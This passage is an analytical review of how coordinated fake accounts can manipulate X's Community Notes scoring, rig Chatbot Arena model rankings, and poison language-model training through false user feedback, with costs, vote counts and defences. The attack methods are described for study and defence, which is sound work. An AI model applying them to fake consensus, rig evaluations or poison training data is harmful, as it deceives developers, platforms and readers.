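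*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a grading rubric that places an answer on a scale between a left-wing text and a right-wing one, with "balanced" in the middle. Replacing either text with a more extreme one moves the middle. The grader may also be politically biased. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models frequently classify neutral news articles as left-leaning. Rewarding answers that such a grader rates as balanced would push a model's answers to the right. Anthropic's paired test is less prone to this error because its grader doesn't have to place a text on a political scale.

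Some evidence suggests that trained models hedge by default. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave neutral responses with several perspectives to all 84 open-ended political prompts. Quizzes that force a model to agree or disagree can't detect this hedging. But *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found a narrower pattern, in which models tended to avoid a direct yes or no on abortion and LGBT rights but often used arguments selectively and ignored opposing views on opinion topics more generally.

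Refusals seem to be a smaller problem. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests, Opus 4.1 5% and Llama 4 9%, while Grok 4 refused almost none. Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 had the highest reported refusal rates but very different even-handedness scores, 95% and 66%. The test compared finished models, so it doesn't show whether training for neutrality changed how often any of them refused. None of these studies measured factual accuracy before and after such training.

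*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested directly for false balance by examining how three models responded to users who expressed scepticism about science. Models that simply tried to please should have become vaguer or given the sceptical view more room, but none of the three did. Llama's use of language asserting the scientific consensus roughly tripled, and Mistral's answers barely changed. However, the experiment varied only the user's attitude, and a model rewarded during training for approval from both sceptics and believers might behave differently.

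## Coordinated accounts against Community Notes

Someone who controls enough accounts can raise a note's bridging score without changing its text. This is difficult in Community Notes because extra votes from one side count for little. But the scoring model infers each person's viewpoint from their past ratings, so the accounts can rate other notes in ways that make them appear to hold different viewpoints.

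### Fake votes from one side and from both

Suppose ten honest raters with a rater factor of −0.5 all give a note a 1 ("helpful"), and ten at +0.5 give it an average of 0.2. Ignoring leniency and the penalties, the note intercept is the midpoint between the two averages, 0.6. If an operator adds fifty accounts at −0.5 that all vote "helpful", the intercept doesn't change, because that side's average was already 1. But ten accounts that pass as members of the +0.5 side and vote "helpful" raise that side's average to 0.6 and the intercept to 0.8.

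This is synthetic consensus. Asking raters to state their politics would be no safer than inferring it from their ratings, since lying on a form takes less effort than building up a rating history.

### How few ratings it takes

Selvam and colleagues measured how vulnerable the core model is, using X's public data up to January 2025. They ran their experiments offline and manipulated no notes on X. They first checked whether planted accounts could acquire a range of apparent viewpoints. The model assigned their 100 simulated accounts rater factors between about −0.4 and 0.4, slightly short of their target of −0.5 to 0.5.

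They then calculated how many extra ratings would push each recent note over the display threshold of 0.40. They left out notes more than two weeks old because X locks a note's status at that age. The table shows the share of notes for which fewer than ten ratings were enough.

| Notes with an intercept below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (already "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
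| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure of 10.7% depends on the assumption that planted accounts can reach any viewpoint found among real raters. The figure is 7.0% over the narrower range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached.

Each row includes the notes in the rows above it, so the last row understates the risk to notes just under the threshold. If all the rows describe the same set of notes, the figures for the wider range imply that more than half of the notes between 0.24 and 0.40 were vulnerable. So a small group could push a note with fair support over the threshold, but not one that raters had firmly rejected. Notes with many ratings were also harder to move. Selvam and colleagues call the notes below the median lower-quality, although a low score can also mean that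 one side dislikes an accurate note.

The estimated cost of manipulating one note is about $30. Each account needs a verified phone number, at about $3 a month, and each vote takes about five cents in labour, so ten accounts voting once cost $30.50. This is probably too low for a first attempt, because it leaves out the ratings that give each account its apparent viewpoint. The simulated accounts each cast 100 of these ratings, which would add $50 for ten accounts at the same five cents a vote. X also requires accounts to be six months old before they can rate. Reusing the accounts could make later attempts cheaper, but with a greater risk of detection.

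Using a language model to operate the accounts would save labour, but each account would still need a phone number. Automating the ten final votes would save only 50 cents, and automating the preparatory ratings would save up to $50. These savings are only calculations, because Selvam and colleagues did not test accounts run by language models. No Community Notes product offers a public API for submitting ratings, and X doesn't let its AI note writers rate notes.

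In the simulation, nobody else rated a note after the planted accounts had voted. On X, a displayed note attracts more raters, who may vote it down again, although many people may have read it by then. The simulation also covered only the core model, without X's added safeguards. These omissions make manipulation look easier than it is. But the search for the smallest number of ratings needed added them one at a time, picking the best available at each step, so it may have missed smaller combinations.

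Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam was an intern there. They have an interest in presenting X's new defence favourably, although they published a weakness in their own product. Outsiders can check the vulnerability results against X's public code and data. The defence is harder to assess because the paper doesn't report how often the defence blocks manipulated notes or mistakenly blocks honest ones.

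### How a "not helpful" rating can raise a score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a vote against a note can increase its intercept. This can happen because the model fits a line through the note's ratings, and the intercept is that line's height at a rater factor of zero.

In an invented example, three raters at −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4 all call a note "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5. The best-fit line is flat, so the intercept is 0.5. A fourth rater, at −1, then votes. The table shows the new line for each extreme vote, again leaving out leniency and the penalties.

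| Fourth rater's vote | Slope of the line | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Not helpful" (0) | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| "Helpful" (1) | −0.90 | 0.06 |

A rating of 0 from the far left tilts the line around a point near the three original raters. The left end drops and the rest rises, including the line's height at zero. Approval now appears to increase from left to right, and the line extends that trend to people in the middle, even though none of them has rated the note.

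In the real model, the penalties on steep lines and high intercepts make the jump smaller. The effect also depends on an unusual pattern, with the existing raters close together on one side of zero and the new rater further out on the same side. If the raters are evenly spread around zero, a "not helpful" vote lowers the score as usual. Selvam and colleagues call the property arguably undesirable. It also means investigators cannot assume that every "not helpful" vote worked against the note.

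### Defences and their costs

X's correlated-rater detection looks for accounts that vote together unusually often. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate scores without them to find notes whose intercepts change a lot. In May 2025 X extended the detection to coordination between note writers and raters, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). Of X's safeguards, this one fits the simulated attack best, because a group that reuses its accounts leaves a growing record of joint votes, although an operator who uses each account only once leaves a much smaller record. A stricter detector would catch more groups but would probably also discard the ratings of honest people who share an interest and vote alike.

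X also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the new score is too low, the note needs more ratings before X shows it. This limits the influence of a small, very active group, and it becomes effective against an operator once the same accounts rate many notes. It also delays notes that depended on X's most active volunteers.

To be displayed, a note must also have at least four "helpful" ratings from raters with positive factors and at least four from raters with negative ones. This requirement should stop a note rated by only one side from qualifying through the seesaw effect alone. It adds little protection against synthetic consensus, because the planted accounts are spread across both sides and can supply the required ratings. It may also delay honest notes when few people on one side are rating.

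Identity checks make each planted account more expensive. X requires contributors to have a phone number from a trusted carrier and an account at least six months old. Stricter checks would raise the price further but exclude some legitimate volunteers. Requiring real-world identification would also conflict with the anonymity X gives contributors to protect them from retaliation.

Raising the display threshold would also make manipulation harder, but X would then show fewer good notes and show them later. Describing each rater with several numbers instead of one would force planted accounts to imitate a more complicated pattern of disagreement. Selvam and colleagues warn that the model might then reward agreement between people who differ in their taste for humour or writing style, which Community Notes is not meant to bridge.

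They think limiting the operator's choice of which notes to rate is more promising. Suppose X asks a random 1% of eligible raters about each note and relies on their answers. Each planted account then has a 1% chance of being asked about the operator's target note. To get an average of ten votes on that note, the operator would need about 1,000 accounts instead of ten, which would cost about $3,000 a month. Even then, the chance that ten or more of them are asked about a given note is only a little over half.

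Contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also asks for ratings through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. X uses these solicited ratings as a check, since relying on them alone would waste most ratings. The system recalculates a note's score from the solicited ratings and blocks the note from display if this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. X introduced this check before the paper appeared.

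A score based on few ratings is noisy, so X will block some honest notes by accident if it tolerates only small differences, and will let some manipulated notes pass if it tolerates large ones. The 1% is only an illustration, and Selvam and colleagues give neither X's actual sampling rate nor the difference it tolerates.

X could also make attacks harder by no longer publishing its code and ratings, which let anyone reconstruct the raters' inferred viewpoints. But researchers need them to find weaknesses and study suspicious voting. X publishes the ratings with a 48-hour delay, so an operator can't use them to follow a note's score in real time.

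### Suppressing good notes

A group can hide a note without disguising its own views, but it has to imitate its opponents to promote a note they dislike. Suppose a note has ten raters on each side and averages 0.8 with both, for an intercept of 0.8. If ten more people at +0.5 join and vote "not helpful", their side's average falls to 0.4 and the intercept to 0.6.

Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of hostile ratings could also push many displayed notes below the threshold. X sometimes keeps a note that qualified at 0.40 on display until its intercept falls below 0.39. It also requires an intercept of 0.50 for wide display if many raters attach critical tags to a note, such as "Sources not included or unreliable". This safeguard may let a hostile group that uses the tags take down a note with fewer votes.

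*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied suppression across the whole system by simulating 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. The researchers gave each note a true helpfulness and a political slant, then generated 1.8 million ratings in roughly the pattern seen on X. They could then compare the algorithm's decisions with the correct ones, which is impossible with real notes because nobody knows their true helpfulness.

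In a smaller test in which every rater rated every note, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With a realistic number of ratings, it generally withheld more than 40%, even though all the raters were honest, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. Sparse ratings probably explain much of the gap, although the notes in the larger simulation also varied more in helpfulness.

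Many of the displayed notes were unhelpful by the simulation's standard, including nearly 80% when the notes were strongly polarised. But small differences can count as errors under that standard. A note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 is an error if the algorithm displays it, and so is a note at 0.41 if the algorithm doesn't. Without hostile raters or polarisation, the displayed notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. True helpfulness is also a number invented for the simulation, so the results don't measure how many accurate notes X loses.

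Truong and colleagues then made some of the raters hostile. When these raters voted against every helpful note, only unhelpful notes appeared once the hostile group reached about 12% of all raters. Below that level, the algorithm removed most of them because it filters out people whose votes often conflict with the final verdicts. Above it, the hostile raters influenced so many verdicts that their votes matched the verdicts.

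Real partisans are more likely to attack only the notes that hurt their side. In this version of the simulation, fewer helpful notes on the targeted side appeared once hostile accounts made up about 5% of raters, and none appeared at about 20%. Notes on the other side were as likely to appear as before. The share of hostile raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from one side.

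These percentages are for an attempt to suppress a whole category of notes. X's data from June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 people. Selvam and colleagues' results suggest that a group that cares about one politician's posts can succeed with far fewer people by concentrating its votes on a few notes.

A platform might be able to detect targeted suppression by looking for a drop in the share of notes that appear. In the simulation, that share fell from about 20% to about 1% for targeted notes. But the platform would have to know which side each note favours, and Truong and colleagues found that the algorithm's own estimates of slant can be inaccurate. They recommend checking slant by an independent method. They also suggest that bringing language models into Community Notes might make coordination easier, but they did not test this.

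The results may not apply to other platforms. Truong and colleagues used X's algorithm because Meta and TikTok don't give researchers access to their data or algorithms. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) says the company first used X's algorithm, then describes a "Helpful Consensus" score that combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus. The helpfulness part counts "helpful" ratings from contributors who have rated enough notes. Extra accounts can inflate this count, so most of the protection against them has to come from the consensus part, which outsiders cannot test.

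### Evidence of coordination on X

Displayed notes often disappear, and usually nobody can tell whether coordination was involved. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) examined 437,396 notes written up to mid-2024 in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 30.2% of those later lost their "helpful" status. After a note was displayed, many more people rated it. Raters with histories similar to the note writer's became more supportive, and those with opposing histories became more hostile. Notes about politics or health disappeared more often than others, as did notes on posts by influential accounts.

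Publicity alone could cause this pattern by bringing in partisans from both sides who vote sincerely. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the hostile votes contributed substantially to the disappearances, but they do not separate organised voting from ordinary disagreement. So a note's disappearance is weak evidence of manipulation. Stronger evidence comes from the behaviour of particular accounts or from messages in which someone asks others to vote.

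The clearest example of suspicious accounts comes from the 2024 UK general election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that opposed notes on 84 tweets by then-prime minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on these tweets. They also regularly wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two were active almost only during the election.

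The identical wording makes coordination much more likely, though people who share a party may well vote alike without coordinating. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and the Conservative Party, the Labour Party and X didn't respond to its questions. Notes on the 84 tweets lost their status more often than usual. Some of that excess might have occurred without the group, because notes about politics and notes on influential accounts are less stable anyway. Some of the removals may not have harmed readers, since some of the group's objections had merit.

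In the United States, Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) found open appeals for votes on notes. In March 2025, the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note corrected the channel's own post on X, which claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. The note had reached "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost that status about 24 hours later. The magazine found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and another called The General.

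The messages prove that the channels tried to organise votes against notes. The timing suggests that subscribers may have caused this note's removal, but that isn't proven, because nearly a third of displayed notes disappear anyway. A better test would be to compare the ratings that arrived after the appeal with those on similar notes that no channel had mentioned.

Some claims go well beyond this evidence. Social Media Today reports that various studies, which it doesn't name, have found organised groups removing notes, and gives this as one reason why 85% of notes never appear. Truong and colleagues' simulation with honest raters suggests that honest disagreement and a shortage of ratings could keep most notes hidden without any organised groups.

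In both the British and the Telegram cases, the aim was to hide notes, and neither report describes accounts posing as people from opposite sides. X's announcement of the May 2025 update, as BetaNews quotes it, concerns ratings that help notes in "achieving helpful status", which, read literally, wouldn't cover votes to remove a note. Social Media Today interprets the update more broadly, saying that X treats coordinated votes in either direction as if they came from one user. The check against solicited ratings, as Selvam and colleagues describe it, can only keep a note from being displayed, so it doesn't protect an accurate note that a group is trying to take down.

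## False votes in model rankings and training data

A platform that finds planted accounts can delete their ratings and recalculate its scores. But developers also use people's ratings to decide which language model is best and to train new models, and deleting false ratings doesn't change a model that has already been trained on them. Researchers have studied false ratings mainly on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, and in the upvotes and downvotes people give to chatbots, neither of which involves a bridging score.

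### Voting for a favoured model

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two models' scores.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that keeping models anonymous does little to stop people from voting for a favourite. For most of the 22 models they tested, a simple classifier based on word counts could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from that model. They then simulated a dishonest voter on a copy of the site's records of about 1.7 million votes. The voter supported the favoured model whenever the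 classifier detected it and otherwise abstained.

Moving the fifth-placed model up to fourth took 322 false votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. Huang and colleagues say that moving a model one place takes under 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions, such as the 1,236 votes needed to move the fourth-placed model to third. Models near the bottom have fewer votes and were easier to move. One rose from 129th place to 125th with 381 false votes.

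The voter also has to go through many comparisons in which the favoured model doesn't appear. Moving the fifth-placed model to first required 206,000 comparisons, or 66 for every vote cast. Site operators can make the attack harder by limiting how many comparisons each account may make. With a limit of 100, for example, the attack would need 2,060 accounts. Without any defences, one account would be enough, and the main expense would be about $440 to build the classifier.

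Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users. While working with Huang and colleagues, its developers began adding logins and CAPTCHA tests. In January 2025 they said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, though a careful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

Huang and colleagues also tested a statistical check that compares each user's votes with the usual pattern. It caught voters who chose at random when their favourite was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking. Publishing slightly altered scores would expose those voters too, but would make the leaderboard less accurate.

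### Votes on other models and on chosen questions

A false vote can help a model that isn't in the comparison. If model A is just behind model B, a vote for C over B lowers B's score and may let A overtake it. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used this effect to raise a target model's rank by voting on every comparison, including those without the target. Across 20,000 simulated comparisons, voting only when the target appeared raised it by four places on average, while voting on every pair raised it by about ten. The target gained five or six places even when it never appeared.

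These targets started at around 92nd place on average. The simulation assumed that the voter knew which models were answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the voter could not always identify them, the two versions of the strategy raised targets by about five and three places. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past win rates, which reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven.

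*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding false votes equal to at most 10% of the data raised some models by up to 20 places, and gains of two or three places often took less than 2%. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. On Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000 votes.

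Honest votes can distort a ranking too. Fleisig and colleagues moved the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th by adding comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Each vote was a fair judgement, so looking for dishonest voters would not reveal the distortion. The method resembles an AI note writer's choice of easy topics. The researchers suggest a similar remedy, which is to group the questions and give each group equal weight.

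Close rankings can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing as little as 0.003% of the data, equivalent to three votes in 100,000, was enough to change the top-ranked model if the votes were selected for their effect on the ranking.

Arena can remove false votes and recalculate its ranking, but by then the ranking may have influenced a developer's decisions. Under Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can privately test several versions of an unreleased model and see the results after as few as 1,000 votes. A hundred false votes would make up a tenth of the votes in a test that size, and could lead a developer to release the wrong version. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests to help developers improve their models. The policy doesn't specify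 whether that data includes the votes.

### False feedback in training data

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user, who can't write a model's answers or edit its training data, could change the model through feedback alone. The simulated user asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoted the false one when it came up. In one test, the false statement described an invented animal called a wag.

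The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on 200 of these examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. Before this training, the model chose the false claims about invented creatures in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it chose them in 51%, or 65% if the user had included the question "What is a Wag?" in the original request. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall ability would miss the problem.

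The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, of which 10% to 40% were false, its answers reverted to what it had learned before. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to teach. After training on the smaller dataset, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks, probably because it could already write such code and training only had to make it do so more often.

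These results come from KTO, a training method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. Another common method, DPO, learns from pairs of answers, and its reported effects were 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. These effects are far smaller than KTO's, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

Hillel and colleagues did not alter any deployed product. They used GPT-5 only to check that a strong model would follow the instruction to choose at random. The ordinary feedback came from a public dataset. A company might filter out hundreds of similar requests before training. Hillel and colleagues contacted the major providers about the problem and acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate the providers' private safeguards.

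Adding more honest feedback did little to weaken the effect of the false examples. In a test with false financial news, a model trained on 100 false examples among 10,000 honest ones chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest feedback cannot cancel the effect of the false examples because it concerns other subjects. On a leaderboard, by contrast, honest votes affect the same scores as false ones, which would explain why larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate.

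Theoretical work gives no single answer on how much false data an attack needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method for an attacker who can only reverse existing preference labels to reach the same reward model with fewer reversals. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and others that an attacker who adds new examples may need many. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that preference labels affect a model less directly than numerical rewards do, so their effect is harder to predict.

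### From false ratings to a trained note writer

Under the RLCF proposal, false ratings could affect a model that writes notes. Planted accounts would first acquire the viewpoints their operator wants. A reward model trained on their ratings would then overestimate how much real people with those viewpoints like certain notes. Trained on those estimates, the writing model would produce more of these notes.

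| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| False ratings give accounts a chosen viewpoint | Simulated on X's real data |
| The accounts change a note's measured score | Simulated on X's real data |
| A predictor of bridging scores learns from the accounts | Inferred from work on other preference data |
| A writer trained on the predictor changes its notes | Inferred, with no published training run |

Selvam and colleagues tested the first two steps. Hillel and colleagues' experiment is indirect evidence for the other two, because they trained the model on the feedback without a separate predictor.

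The Supernotes jury shows how the third step could work, because it treats a planted account the same as an honest person with the same rater factor and leniency. Suppose honest raters at +0.4 approve of 20% of the notes that defend a certain politician, while planted accounts at +0.4 approve of all of them. If planted accounts cast a third of the ratings at +0.4 on these notes, an accurate model of the data would predict 47% approval, even for the honest raters. Honest ratings of notes on other subjects would do little to correct this.

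Deleting the accounts would fix the measured scores at the next recalculation, but the developer would still have to retrain the reward model without those accounts' ratings and then retrain the writer. X publishes its ratings, so outside developers may also have trained on copies that include ratings from the deleted accounts.

Human raters can limit the damage, because they would reject most notes that only the planted accounts liked. Retraining the reward model on these new ratings would correct it, so the operator of the planted accounts would have to keep adding false ratings. CN Grok, X's customised note-writing model, already learns from past ratings, but there is no public evidence that false ratings have affected it.

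### Whether a small group is worth capturing

A single ranking based on everyone's votes can ignore a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, which 60% of users rank from a to f and 40% rank in reverse. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so its top three models are the three the minority likes least. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking in which, for any k, no more than about 1/k of users prefer some excluded model to all of the top k. In the example, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three, so f should move up. They assume that users vote consistently, and they do not study false votes.

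A bridging score also protects minorities, but this makes a small group's ratings more useful to someone with false accounts. Suppose a population has a group of 900 and a group of 100, and 80% of the large group and 20% of the small group approve of a text. If 50 false accounts join the small group and approve of the text, they make up a third of that group but less than 5% of everyone. Overall approval rises only from 74% to 75%, but the small group's approval rises from 20% to 47%, and the average of the two groups' approval rates rises from 50% to 63%.

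Requiring agreement can therefore make manipulation harder or easier, depending on the text and the formula. The next table shows the fewest false accounts needed to move a text across a 50% threshold. The midpoint corresponds to the note intercept in the simplified two-group case.

| Aim | Approval, group of 900 | Approval, group of 100 | Overall average | Midpoint | Lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
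| Promote a text the large group likes | 80% | 10% | 0 | 13 | 80 |
| Promote a text the small group likes | 30% | 60% | 340 | 34 | 360 |
| Hide a text both groups like | 60% | 60% | 201 | 51 | 21 |

Scoring by the lower group's approval never makes it easier to promote a text than scoring by the overall average, because a text that passes in both groups also passes overall. But hiding a text takes only a little over a tenth as many false votes, since an operator needs to lower approval only in the small group.

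The midpoint has a different weakness. In the second row, 70% of the large group disapproves of the text, yet 34 false accounts in the small group are enough to promote it. The overall average would require ten times as many. A platform using the midpoint could block this text by also requiring a minimum level of approval in each group, but that would make other texts easier to hide.

Research on fair classifiers, programs that must treat groups alike when making decisions about people, found something similar. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the same share of false training data reduced accuracy more when the fairness requirement was stricter. The attack algorithms drew their false examples from the smallest subgroup, and the majority lost more accuracy than the minority.

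The calculations above assume that everyone rates the text and that false accounts can join either group freely. On Community Notes, an account first has to build up a suitable rating history, and X's safeguards may discard its votes. But most notes get few ratings, so one side of a note may have only five or ten honest raters instead of a hundred. Five false accounts would then make up a third to a half of that side.
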